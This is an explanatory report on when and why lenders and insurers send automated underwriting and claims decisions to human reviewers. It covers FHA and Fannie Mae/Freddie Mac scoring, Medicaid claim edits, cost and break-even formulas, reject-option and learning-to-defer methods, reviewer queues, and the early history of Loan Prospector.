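# Human review of exceptions in automated underwriting and claims processing: what it costs, and when it is dropped

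## How automated systems pass cases to people

Automated underwriting uses software to judge whether a lender should make a loan or an insurer should issue a policy. Automated claims processing uses software to check a bill against the rules of an insurance plan, work out what the insurer owes, and pay or refuse the claim. Both kinds of system send some cases to a person, usually because information is missing or looks wrong. A person's time costs far more than a computer's, so a lender or insurer that wants the full saving from automation always has a reason to cut human review. Some have found cheaper ways to do the review, while others have stopped doing it or now require only a person's signature at the end.

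Mortgages and medical claims show the hand-over from software to people most clearly, because American public bodies publish the rules for both.

### One mortgage application

When a couple applies for a mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the FHA covers the lender against default. The lender enters the couple's debts, income, savings, monthly payment and house value into an automated underwriting system, along with a credit report. The lender must verify all of this information, according to the FHA handbook text in HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015). If the verified income is more than 5 percent below the amount entered, the lender must score the loan again.

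The lender's software passes the data to a scoring algorithm named TOTAL, which returns either "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, "Accept" means that FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, and "Refer" means that a human underwriter must take the case. TOTAL has no "reject" result. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have their own systems, which return similar results labeled "Refer with Caution" and "Caution", respectively. Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* says that a Caution is not a rejection.

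After an Accept, the lender does not have to analyze the couple's credit history. HUD said in a rulemaking notice on the scorecard that the underwriter of such a loan need not certify having personally reviewed the credit application. But staff still check the data behind the score, and an underwriter still reviews the appraisal. The system can also return a halfway result, in which the borrower's credit passes but the loan breaks some other rule. In *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023), Fannie Mae tells lenders who get this result to check the data, see whether the borrower can document more income or make a larger down payment, and resubmit. If the result stays the same, the lender may be able to underwrite the loan by hand.

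A loan can also go to manual underwriting after the automated system returns an Accept. The FHA handbook lists ten conditions that require the lender to do this, including a bankruptcy discharged within the past two years and a fall of more than 20 percent in business income.

Manual underwriting is slow because it requires so much judgement. FHA's *Manual Underwriting of the Borrower* (2016), a set of training slides, takes the underwriter through a couple's housing payments, then their instalment debts, then their credit cards. For late payments, the underwriter must decide whether the cause was disregard for the debt, an inability to manage money, or events outside the couple's control. The handbook does not list acceptable events, but the slides give the death or serious illness of a wage earner as an example and rule out divorce. A letter from the borrower is not enough without supporting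 documents, and the underwriter must write down the reasons for any exception.

### One medical claim

*Process Claim* (2012), a model process from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes what happens when a clinic bills Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The system assigns the claim a control number and runs automated checks, which the industry calls edits. "Fatal" edits test whether the claim is complete, in the right format and on time. A claim that fails one goes back to the clinic and the process stops.

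The remaining edits check whether the clinic is enrolled, the patient was eligible on the day of treatment, the plan covers the service, and the service fits the diagnosis. The system then runs "audits", which here means checks against past records. It looks for an earlier copy of the same claim, any authorisation the service needed, and signs that the treatment was clinically inappropriate. If nothing fails, it applies the coding rules, calculates the price and sends the claim for payment.

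When a claim fails one of these later checks, the state's rules determine whether the system denies or suspends it. In the HHS example, the system denies a dental bill for an adult whose plan does not cover adult dental care. A suspended claim, which commercial insurers call a pended claim, stays out of automatic processing until a person acts on it. The reviewer may ask the clinic for more information. If the reviewer resolves the problem in the clinic's favour, the claim returns to automatic processing at the pricing step. Otherwise the clinic receives an error report.

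HUD forbids lenders to accept or deny an FHA loan on an automated score alone, so a person must be involved before a loan is refused. A claims system can deny a claim by itself, and how often it does so depends partly on its settings. In an instruction on claims where another insurer should pay before Medicare, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, listed eight reason codes that make the system hold a claim for manual review. For contractors that handle medical equipment, the same instruction listed eight other codes that lead to denial. Moving a code from the review list to the denial list would be a small technical change, but it would take a person out of the decision.

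### Exceptions and how to count them

An exception is a case that the automated system passes to a person instead of deciding. The couple's loan becomes one if TOTAL returns a Refer, and the clinic's bill becomes one if the system pends it. In straight-through processing, which health insurers call auto-adjudication, the system handles the whole case without human involvement. The term "straight-through processing" fits claims better than mortgages, because people still check data and appraisals on an accepted loan. That difference is shrinking, though. Fannie Mae's *The mortgage industry's leading underwriting system* lists bank assets, wages, employment and Social Security income among the items that its Desktop Underwriter software can now validate from digital records.

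The exception rate is the number of exceptions as a share of all cases entering the system. The same cases can produce different rates depending on what is counted as an exception, so a rate means little unless its author states what it counts. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims and its system pends 100. Patients and clinics then dispute 30 of the other 900, and staff reopen them. The exception rate is 10 percent if only pended claims count, but people worked on 13 percent of the claims. FICO's *Claims Automation for Health Plans*, a software vendor's account, notes that such disputes can involve the claims, clinical and call-centre teams. Similarly, a count of Refers in mortgage underwriting leaves out every accepted loan that the lender later had to underwrite by hand.

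Most exceptions belong to the long tail, which is the many kinds of unusual case that are each rare. FHA's ten conditions include several narrow ones, such as a short sale within the past three years or $1,000 or more in disputed delinquent accounts. Another is a catch-all for any information that TOTAL cannot take in or evaluate, which suggests that nobody could write a full list.

### Why a case becomes an exception

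Missing data is the most obvious reason a system passes a case to a person. When a borrower has no credit score, the software has little to assess. According to FHA's slides, the lender must then assemble at least three credit references, from sources such as rent, telephone or utility bills, and confirm each one, sometimes from twelve months of cancelled cheques. What counts as missing changes over time. By 2024, when Freddie Mac published *Mortgages for Borrowers Without Credit Scores*, its system could accept some of these borrowers after assessing the cash flow in their accounts.

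Records can also conflict. An undisclosed mortgage may turn up, or two insurers may each appear responsible for the same bill. Not every conflict produces an exception. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes "potential red flag" messages, one of which appears when a lender has resubmitted a loan so often that someone may be manipulating the data. The message doesn't change the software's recommendation, so it is useful only if a person at the lender reads it and follows up.

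Unusual cases are often also high in value. FICO mentions claims that plans pend because the patient's health is unusual or acute. Insurers also screen for claims that are just expensive or statistically odd, comparing the cost and the length of a hospital stay with past norms. ICD10monitor's *Pulling Back the Curtain* describes this screening as triage that isn't necessarily meant to find incorrect claims. It typically uses billing data and not the doctor's notes, so a reviewer who reads the notes may find a good reason for the cost.

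A claim suspected of fraud leaves both the normal process and the normal payment timetable. RACmonitor's *Making the Case for Clean Claims* cites a federal rule that payers must settle 90 percent of "clean" claims within 30 days. Claims under investigation for fraud or under review for medical necessity do not count as clean.

The last main cause is a legal duty to involve a person. If the applicant works for HUD, the lender must send the finished file to a HUD official for final approval even after an Accept, regardless of the applicant's credit. Better data or software can reduce the other kinds of exception, but this kind will remain until the rule changes.

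### Exception handling and oversight

Exception handling means that people decide the cases the machine could not, as when an underwriter takes up an application marked Refer or a reviewer takes up a pended claim. Oversight means that people check the machine's decisions and have the power to change them.

A post-decision audit checks a sample of cases after the decision has been made. In mortgage lending, Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review of Approval Conditions* (2026) requires lenders to review selected loans after closing, including the data they entered into Desktop Underwriter. If a figure was wrong by more than the permitted margin, the lender must run the loan through the software again or reassess it by hand. If the loan turns out to have been ineligible, the lender must report it to Fannie Mae. The audit has limited power because the borrower already has the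 money, but it can change the loan's standing with Fannie Mae and show the lender where its process goes wrong.

Medicare checks claims both before and after payment, but an official record that a claim was reviewed does not prove that a person looked at it. CMS includes automated coding edits in a booklet's table of "claim review programs". According to another copy of the booklet, only "complex" review requires licensed professionals to read further documents.

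An organisation can cut oversight without changing how it handles exceptions. FHA did roughly this on June 23, 2026. Until then, lenders had to order a field review, in which an appraiser visits the property, for at least 10 percent of the loans they picked for quality control. Maryland Legal Alert for Financial Services' *FHA Eliminates Mandatory Appraisal Field Reviews for Quality Control Reviews* adds that certain riskier loans had also needed one, such as those that defaulted early or drew a complaint from the borrower. FHA made all of these visits optional. Lenders must still evaluate appraisal reports, and FHA encourages them to use desk reviews, automated valuations and public records. The change concerned appraisal quality control, so an underwriter must still take every Refer, and the exception rate would stay the same. The example is imperfect because a field review tests a human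 appraiser's valuation, not TOTAL's assessment of the borrower.

A lender could instead let its software decide most of the cases it now refers to people, and keep auditing a sample of the decisions.

### Four outcomes and a test

When human review costs more than an organisation wants to pay, one of four things can happen to it:

- The organisation widens the machine's authority, so that the system decides cases it used to pass on. Freddie Mac's treatment of borrowers without credit scores is a mild example.
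- The organisation removes the reviewer. Cases go through, or fail, with nobody looking, although the system has become no better at judging them.
- Review becomes nominal: a person signs but does not examine the case.
- The organisation reorganises review so that it pays, for instance by aiming it at the cases where it finds the most errors.

The exception rate falls both when an automated system is given authority to decide more cases and when the human reviewer is removed, so an outside observer can tell the two apart only by the errors that follow. If review continues in name only, the exception rate may not change, and detecting this requires other evidence, such as the minutes a reviewer spends on each case.

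Three questions therefore apply to every case below: whether the records show that the organisation cut review because of its cost, whether it cut exception handling or oversight, and what happened to errors afterwards. A saving is not enough to establish that cost was the reason, since a firm may also drop review to win business faster or because its software has improved. The best evidence of the reason is what people inside the organisation wrote at the time. The question about errors is usually the hardest to answer, because reviewers are the people who find them. An organisation that cuts review may record fewer mistakes while making more, so appeals, defaults and outside audits are better evidence than its own error count.

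ABA Banking Journal's *FHA ends field review requirement for certain mortgages* (2026) quotes FHA as saying that the expense of field reviews "often outweighed the limited risk mitigation benefits", though the agency also cited a presidential order on access to mortgage credit. The average field review cost $425, according to *HUD Announces 14 Regulatory Changes to Help Lower Housing Costs* (2026) from NAHB, the home builders' trade association. *HUD announces policy changes to its Single Family mortgage insurance program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives FHA's estimate of the saving as about $3.3 million a year, which would equal fewer than 8,000 visits. FHA cut oversight, but whether it removed the reviewer or reorganised the review depends on whether desk reviews catch what the visits caught. It is too early to know, because an inflated appraisal may do no visible harm until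 a borrower defaults and someone has to sell the house.

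## The arithmetic of exceptions

FHA made its field reviews optional after weighing their cost against the risk they removed. An insurer can make a similar calculation for its whole claims operation, starting with the average cost of processing a claim.

### The cost of an average case

Let a be the cost of running one case through the machine, e the exception rate, and h the cost of the human work on one exception. Every case goes through the machine and a share e also goes to a person, so the average cost per case is

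C = a + e·h

If the old manual process cost m per case, automation saves money as long as C is less than m. The two are equal at the break-even exception rate:

e* = (m − a) / h

A hypothetical insurer used to spend an average of $20 per claim. Its new system costs $1 per claim and pends 20 percent of claims for staff review. Each review costs $60, three times the old average, because the system now decides many of the simple claims that kept that average low. The average claim now costs $1 + 0.20 × $60 = $13, a saving of 35 percent.

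The system decides 80 percent of claims without human review, but human review accounts for $12 of the $13 average cost per claim. The system breaks even at an exception rate of 19/60, or about 32 percent, so it would lose money if it sent one claim in three to reviewers. Free software would reduce the average cost only to $12, while cutting the exception rate to 5 percent would reduce it to $4 and raise the saving to 80 percent.

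This sum covers exception handling but not oversight. Suppose the insurer also has someone check every claim the machine decided, at $5 a check. If 20 percent of claims are exceptions, the checks add 0.80 × $5 = $4 to the average cost per claim. That cost rises to $17, and the saving falls from 35 percent to 15 percent. If 5 percent are exceptions, the checks add $4.75 and the exceptions only $3. A firm that lowers its exception rate may therefore find that oversight has become its largest expense and the obvious next one to cut.

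*The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, argues that the economic case for automation depends on how the cost of checking a decision compares with the cost of making one. When software copies fields out of a document, a person can check the result quickly, so the tool saves money even if someone checks everything. When the work is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as long as deciding. If the invented insurer's checks cost $15 instead of $5, the average claim would cost $25 to handle, more than under the manual process.

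### When a review pays

Checking a decision that the machine has already made is worth the money if

p·d·L > r

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, L is the loss that the correction avoids, and r is the cost of the review.

If 4 percent of the insurer's automated decisions are wrong, a reviewer catches 75 percent of the errors, and each error costs $400, then an average check costs $5 and avoids 0.04 × 0.75 × $400 = $12 of losses. If better software cuts the error rate to 1 percent, the same check avoids only $3 of losses, less than it costs, even though the reviewer is as good as before and each remaining error does as much harm. By this test the insurer is right to drop the checks, since on 80,000 automated decisions that would save $400,000 and let through 600 errors that reviewers would have caught, at a cost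 of $240,000.

The answer also changes if somebody else bears the loss. In the earlier example with a 4 percent error rate, if $300 of each $400 loss falls on the customer, the $5 check is still worth $12 to the insurer and the customer together, but only $3 to the insurer, which pays for it. The insurer has even less incentive to check for wrongful denials. If the machine wrongly denies a $400 claim and the patient pays the bill, the insurer is $400 better off, unless an appeal, a fine or a lost customer offsets the gain. An insurer that looked only at its own costs would check payments carefully and denials hardly at all. HUD's rule that a person must be involved before a lender refuses an FHA loan counters this incentive, because it applies regardless of what the review is worth to the lender.

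*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version of the test that allows for reviewers' mistakes. If the machine's reading of a field is correct with probability q, and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability r_H, then review pays only when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. For the insurer's claims, r_H is 1 percent (the quarter of errors that the reviewer misses) and c/L is 1.25 percent, so review pays when the machine is less than 97.75 percent likely to be right. Review never pays if reviewers introduce enough new errors, or cost enough compared with the loss, to bring the right-hand side down to zero. The threshold differs from field to field, since a wrong account number may cost far more than a misspelled street.

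Whether a prediction is worth reviewing can also depend on which kind of error it might be. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In its main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, a person should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33 percent. The cost ratios are illustrative, and a claims department could substitute its own figures for wrongful payments and wrongful denials.

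The value of d matters as much as that of p, and a firm can easily overestimate it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, with AI flagging suspect cases for officials to correct. When officials corrected every real error the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI-flagged reviews alone, compared with 17 when officials corrected 60 percent. Failed corrections still took up review time, so a lower d reduces the benefit of review but not its cost.

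People may not follow the rule exactly, and AI reviewers don't either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts to check and told it that a lookup took three minutes and an error that got through wasted ten hours. With those figures, checking every line was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5 percent. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, switching near the break-even rate. That was a mistake, because partial checks had some value in this task. The study also compared reviewed drafts from Anthropic's smaller Haiku model with unreviewed drafts from its larger Sonnet model. No errors got through either way, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long. The test covered only 20 sets of documents.

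### Delay

Exceptions also limit how fast a process can be. If the machine decides 80 percent of claims in seconds and a person takes five days on each of the rest, the average claim takes one day, and faster software can't improve on that. The average time can't fall below the exception rate multiplied by the time an exception takes. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing. The average also obscures the difference between the four customers in five who get an answer in seconds and the one who waits five days.

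Most of those five days is likely to be waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in turn, with review times that vary widely around a fixed average. The average wait before a review begins is then the average review time multiplied by

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases. At 80 percent utilisation the multiplier is 4, and at 95 percent it is 19. If a review takes half an hour, the wait is two working hours in the first case and nine and a half in the second.

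A manager who looks only at cost will prefer the higher utilisation. If the whole $60 per exception is wages, raising utilisation from 80 to 95 percent spreads the same wages over more cases and lowers h, the cost per exception, to about $50.50. The average claim then costs about $11 to process instead of $13, but people with pended claims wait nearly five times as long.

The same thing can happen without anyone deciding on it. If staffing and claim volume stay the same, a rise in the exception rate from 20 percent to just under 24 percent raises utilisation from 80 to 95 percent. At 25 percent, the reviewers have no spare time and the backlog grows without limit. A team sharing one queue has shorter waits than a lone reviewer at the same utilisation, because each case goes to whoever is free first, but its waits also climb steeply as utilisation nears 100 percent.

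### Choosing which cases to refer

The formulas so far take the exception rate as given, but someone has to choose it. Many systems give each decision a confidence score and send the case to a person when the score falls below a threshold. C. K. Chow published the standard analysis of such thresholds for pattern-recognition systems in 1970. Chow let the machine "reject" a case, meaning decline to answer it, so a rejected claim in this sense is one sent to a person, not one the insurer refuses.

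*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes Chow's model, which assigns one cost to a wrong answer and another to a rejection. The cheapest policy is to reject a case whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should reject when the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c, the form given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For the invented insurer, c is $60/$400, or 0.15, so the machine should refer a claim to a human reviewer when that probability is at most 85 percent.

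Suppose that the insurer receives 1,000 claims. The machine is 99 percent sure of 500 of them, 91 percent sure of 300, 80 percent sure of 120 and 60 percent sure of 80. If the scores are accurate and reviewers make no mistakes, different thresholds give these results:

| Refer claims when confidence is | Claims referred | Errors left | Cost of referrals | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
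| Never | 0 | 88 | $0 | $35,200 | $35,200 |
| Below 70% | 80 | 56 | $4,800 | $22,400 | $27,200 |
| Below 85% | 200 | 32 | $12,000 | $12,800 | $24,800 |
| Below 95% | 500 | 5 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

Each step down the table removes errors and adds referrals, and Chow's threshold of 85 percent gives the lowest total. It leaves 32 errors in 800 automated decisions, which is the 4 percent error rate used above.

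The result depends heavily on whose losses are counted. If the insurer counts only the $100 of each error that it bears, c rises to 0.6 and the threshold falls to 40 percent. When a machine chooses between paying and denying, its confidence in the more likely answer is always at least 50 percent, so it would never refer a claim.

The confidence scores can be used to decide which claims to check, as well as which to treat as exceptions. A $5 check avoids $27 of losses on average for each of the 300 claims at 91 percent confidence, but only $3 for each of the 500 claims at 99 percent. Checking only the 300 would cost $1,500 instead of $4,000 and still catch about 20 of the 24 errors that checking all 800 would catch.

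Chow's approach requires a firm to express the losses from errors and referrals in the same units, which can be hard. Selective classification avoids this by measuring coverage, the share of cases that the machine decides, separately from selective risk, the average loss on those cases. The firm can set a maximum risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, which is to rank cases by expected loss and refer those above a cutoff.

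A firm that hires a fixed number of reviewers implicitly sets a price on errors. If the insurer has staff for only 80 referrals, it must use the 70 percent threshold. The next claim in line has a 20 percent chance of error, so a $60 review would avoid $80 of losses on average. Capacity for one more review is therefore worth $20, and an insurer that doesn't add it accepts errors that would cost less to prevent.

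### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't reflect whether a reviewer would do any better than the machine. Some claims are hard for the machine to decide because the records are contradictory, and a person may struggle with them too. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the system learns from past cases both how to decide and when to hand a case to a particular human expert.

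In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the basic rule is that the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about a case as the machine's best answer is. A machine that is 60 percent sure of a claim should keep it if the reviewer would get such claims right 55 percent of the time, but a machine that is 90 percent sure should pass the claim on if the reviewer would be right 99 percent of the time. This version of the rule treats human time as free, though the original added a fixed charge for each deferral.

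Yu and colleagues derived a related test for a whole group of referred cases. Review makes the system more accurate only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on that group. In their river study, the break-even accuracy was about 93 percent, so a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time would have made the results worse. The test compares the reviewer and the machine on the hard cases, where both are less accurate than usual.

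Learning to defer requires a large number of human decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with online fraud, where analysts might review 5 percent of purchases. To train the system, a firm needs a human decision on every past case in the training data, including the 95 percent that analysts never saw. With several experts, it needs a decision from each of them on every case. If all ten analysts on a team reviewed the same referrals to produce this data, the team could handle only a tenth as many referrals.

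Letting the machine specialise also carries a risk. Because the deferred cases don't count towards its training, it may become useless at them. If the analysts are away or overworked, the machine can't handle their cases. An insurer that trained its system this way would find it harder to cut reviewers later, or would do more damage if it cut them anyway.

The largest gap that Leitão and colleagues found is that the method ignores how many cases each person can handle. It picks the best decision-maker for each case separately, so an analyst who is better than the rest at everything gets every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits each expert's workload and weights some errors more heavily than others. The test data were synthetic bank-account applications, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. The weighting is essential there,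 because a system that accepted every application would be right 98.9 percent of the time and catch no fraud. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) aims to reduce the cost of training by limiting the questions put to experts.

### Pricing the reviewer's time

Much of this work assumes that each review costs a fixed amount. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that most firms have a fixed team, so one more referral delays every case behind it. They call the cost of this delay the shadow price of capacity and add it to the direct cost of the review. The machine should refer a case only if the expected cost of its own error is at least the sum of the two.

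The best threshold therefore moves with the backlog. When the queue is short, the invented insurer should refer any claim with an expected loss of at least $60, equivalent to a 15 percent chance of error. If the backlog adds a shadow price of $40, the threshold rises to $100, or a 25 percent chance of error. A person would then review a claim with a 20 percent chance of error on a quiet day, but the machine would decide the same claim on a busy day. This is efficient on average but hard to defend to the customer whose claim arrived on the busy day.

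Wang and Rachev also considered what a firm should do when the machine becomes less reliable, for example because the mix of cases has changed. Reviewers have the least time when this happens, but the firm should still refer more cases to them and let the queue grow for a while if the cost of the machine's extra errors rises by more than the shadow price does.

Suppose a firm in Wang and Rachev's model sets a maximum risk for automated decisions and must send anything riskier to a person. If those cases arrive on average faster than the staff can finish them, no threshold rule can stop the backlog from growing forever unless the firm breaks its own risk limit. Wang and Rachev list two remedies, hiring more reviewers and taking on fewer cases. A firm that does neither will probably break the limit, because customers can see a growing backlog but usually can't see that an automated decision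 was riskier.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reached a similar view of thresholds by studying social media. They cite Facebook figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million per reviewer. Platforms typically send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed cutoffs. This creates long queues in busy periods and leaves reviewers idle in quiet ones, while the machine makes mistakes just outside the cutoffs. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to review if the loss a review could prevent outweighs the delay it would add, and they estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, their rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

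The benefit of taking the queue into account depends on how busy the reviewers are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, used a similar rule to decide which of a language model's answers to send to experts, and tested it on medical exam questions, among others. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could clear each question before the next arrived, but it became essential for keeping costs down when they were slower. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their rule accounts for the experts' time but not their mistakes.

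A busy firm can also shorten each review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by supposing that the chance of an error surviving falls exponentially with the minutes spent looking for it. If p is the chance of an error before review, L the loss, t the time spent and θ the price of a reviewer's minute, the firm should choose t to minimise

θ·t + L·p·exp(−κt)

where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length of review, t = ln(κpL/θ)/κ.

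A short review can be a sensible response to a queue. Suppose a reviewer catches 75 percent of errors in five minutes, which makes κ about 0.28, and the error rate and loss are still 4 percent and $400. If a minute of review costs $1, the best review lasts about 5.4 minutes. If a backlog raises that cost to $3, the best review lasts 1.4 minutes and catches about a third of the errors. Above roughly $4.40 a minute, it is best not to review at all.

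### Where the formulas go wrong

The cost formula treats h as a constant, but the average cost of an exception depends on which exceptions are left. Suppose the insurer's 200 exceptions per 1,000 claims consist of 150 easy ones at $40 each and 50 hard ones at $120, which gives the average of $60. New software takes over the easy ones, and the exception rate drops to 5 percent. A forecast that kept h at $60 would put the average cost per claim at $4. The true cost is $1 + 0.05 × $120 = $7, so the saving is 65 percent instead of 80 percent. Exceptions have fallen by three-quarters but the human work by only half, so a firm that cut its staff in proportion to the exception count would have half the people it needed.

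The value of h does not fall smoothly either. Salaried reviewers cost the same when there is less to review, so a lower exception rate saves money only once the firm reduces their hours or gives them other work. If there is suddenly more to review, overtime and temporary staff will probably cost more per case than the regular team.

The reviewer's accuracy changes too, even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists who correctly identified 82.74 percent of healthy cases as healthy in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. The late-morning rate means nearly two-thirds more false alarms for the same number of healthy patients. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, against a typical load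 of 50. Both teams built systems that send fewer cases to a person whose accuracy is dropping, and both reported better results than with methods that assume constant accuracy. The tests used simulated experts, so the size of the gain in a real office is unknown.

The insurer's $5 check pays for itself as long as the reviewer catches at least 31 percent of errors. If heavy workloads tire reviewers and push the catch rate below that, the check is no longer worth its cost under the formula, although lighter workloads might make it worthwhile again. A manager who uses the formula therefore needs to know whether the catch rate, d, is low because the errors are hard to find or because reviewers lack the time to find them.

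Even a rested reviewer may catch fewer errors than expected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that the value of a second check depends on how often it misses the errors that the first check missed. Suppose that the software's own checks miss 10 percent of errors and a reviewer misses 20 percent of all errors. If the two were independent, 2 percent of errors would get past both. But a reviewer who reads the same incomplete file as the software may miss 60 percent of the errors that the software missed, in which case 6 percent would get past both. To estimate the reviewer's miss rate on these errors properly, the insurer would have to test reviewers on errors that its system actually missed.

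The machine's confidence scores may also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. More elaborate methods don't always help. Yu and colleagues built a system for river stations that combined six signals of uncertainty. It ranked the machine's errors slightly better than confidence alone did, but Chow's rule still produced lower costs on the river where they had developed the system. When they moved it to ten other river stations, a safeguard against unfamiliar data flagged every case as an exception. Sending every case to reviewers gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only assuming that reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number.

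The hardest quantity to know is p, since it is mostly reviewers who find the errors. Saketos and colleagues built their method around this problem. When their system accepts an answer, it gets no information about whether the answer was right. If its early estimate of the machine's accuracy on one kind of case is too high, it stops referring those cases to reviewers and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. They address this by assuming the worst about the machine's accuracy on each kind of case until enough reviews have come back.

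An insurer can get the same protection by auditing a random sample of claims after they are decided. Checking 10 percent of its automated decisions would add 40 cents to the average cost of handling a claim and lower the saving from 35 percent to 33 percent. With 100,000 claims a year, the insurer would check 8,000 decisions, enough to show whether the error rate was still near 4 percent.

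## Underwriting: how the share of cases sent to people fell

A mortgage lender eventually learns which approvals were mistakes, because those borrowers stop paying. Freddie Mac had repayment records for millions of loans, and in the mid-1990s it began using them to decide which applications its software could accept without an underwriter. Between the 1995 and 2002 versions of that software, the share of applications passed to people fell by about two-thirds. Life insurers have been trying to do something similar since 2012 but have made much less progress.

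### From a bottleneck to a scorecard

In 1992 and 1993, so many Americans refinanced their mortgages that lenders couldn't keep up. *Automated Underwriting*, a conference paper by three Freddie Mac employees (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), reports that borrowers struggled to reach a lender by phone and that approved loans took an average of two months to close. Underwriters assessed every file by hand, so a lender could handle a surge only by finding more underwriters.

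Mortgage underwriters applied "knockout" rules, such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income, that a computer could also apply. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) explains that these rules settled only the easy cases. When an application failed one test but did well on another, the underwriter relied on experience. Several firms, including Countrywide, wrote software that copied what experienced underwriters did. It was fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted its accuracy. Mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters had seen enough of them to learn which weaknesses mattered, and the software repeated their mistakes.

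Other firms studied the loans rather than the underwriters, using records of past mortgages to estimate which features were associated with default. The down payment and the borrower's credit score both mattered a great deal. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. The ratio of debt payments to income, which underwriters had watched closely, added little to the prediction. Foote and colleagues' explanation is that people tend to default when they lose a job or fall ill while owing more than the house is worth, and their income when they applied does little to predict either.

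Freddie Mac at first used these findings to decide how much human review each borrower should get. In July 1995 it told lenders to give a basic review to borrowers with scores above 660, a more comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one to those below 620. It also produced a one-page worksheet that converted an application into "risk units", and it normally accepted no more than 15. Debt payments above 50.5 percent of income added 30 units, but a credit score above 790 subtracted 16, so a borrower with both, and with an ordinary down payment and savings, had a total of 14. A borrower with much lower debts and a score of 640 had 17 and failed. A Freddie Mac executive quoted in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* said that the old guidelines did not let lenders trade one factor off against another in this way.

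### Two systems with different rules

Freddie Mac built its statistical rules into a program named Loan Prospector, which it tested with a few lenders in 1994 and released in February 1995. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. With either program, a lender could find out within minutes whether a loan qualified, but Loan Prospector also changed which borrowers could qualify. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, and it adopted rules like Loan Prospector's only around 1997 (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*).

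An Accept from Loan Prospector meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis, while a Caution sent it to the lender's underwriters. Some lenders put every application through one of the two systems, even for loans they planned to keep, and gave their underwriters the ones it didn't accept.

Lenders were slow to adopt either system. In November 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400, and neither company would accept the other's results, so a lender that wanted to compare the two had to pay twice. One lender told a trade journal that the system did not seem to save anything after fees, though it could cut costs when volumes were volatile. In the first half of 1997 the two systems handled less than a quarter of eligible loans.

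Then another refinancing wave arrived. Loan Prospector evaluated 528,809 loans in 1997, 2.07 million in 1998 and 7.38 million in 2001 (Freddie Mac, 2002). By 2003 the fee had fallen to about $20, and the lender could resubmit an application up to 15 times for that price. A Fannie Mae study reported in ALTA's *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) found that retail lenders using automated underwriting at the point of sale saved about $1,300 a loan. That figure may be too high, because Fannie Mae was selling such a system and the lenders reported the savings themselves.

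### The same applications, three versions

The exception rate could fall over several years because better borrowers were applying. To rule this out, Gates and colleagues took the applications that lenders had put through Loan Prospector in 2002 and ran them through reconstructions of the 1995, 2000 and 2002 versions. Each version processed the same applications, so any difference in the results came from the software.

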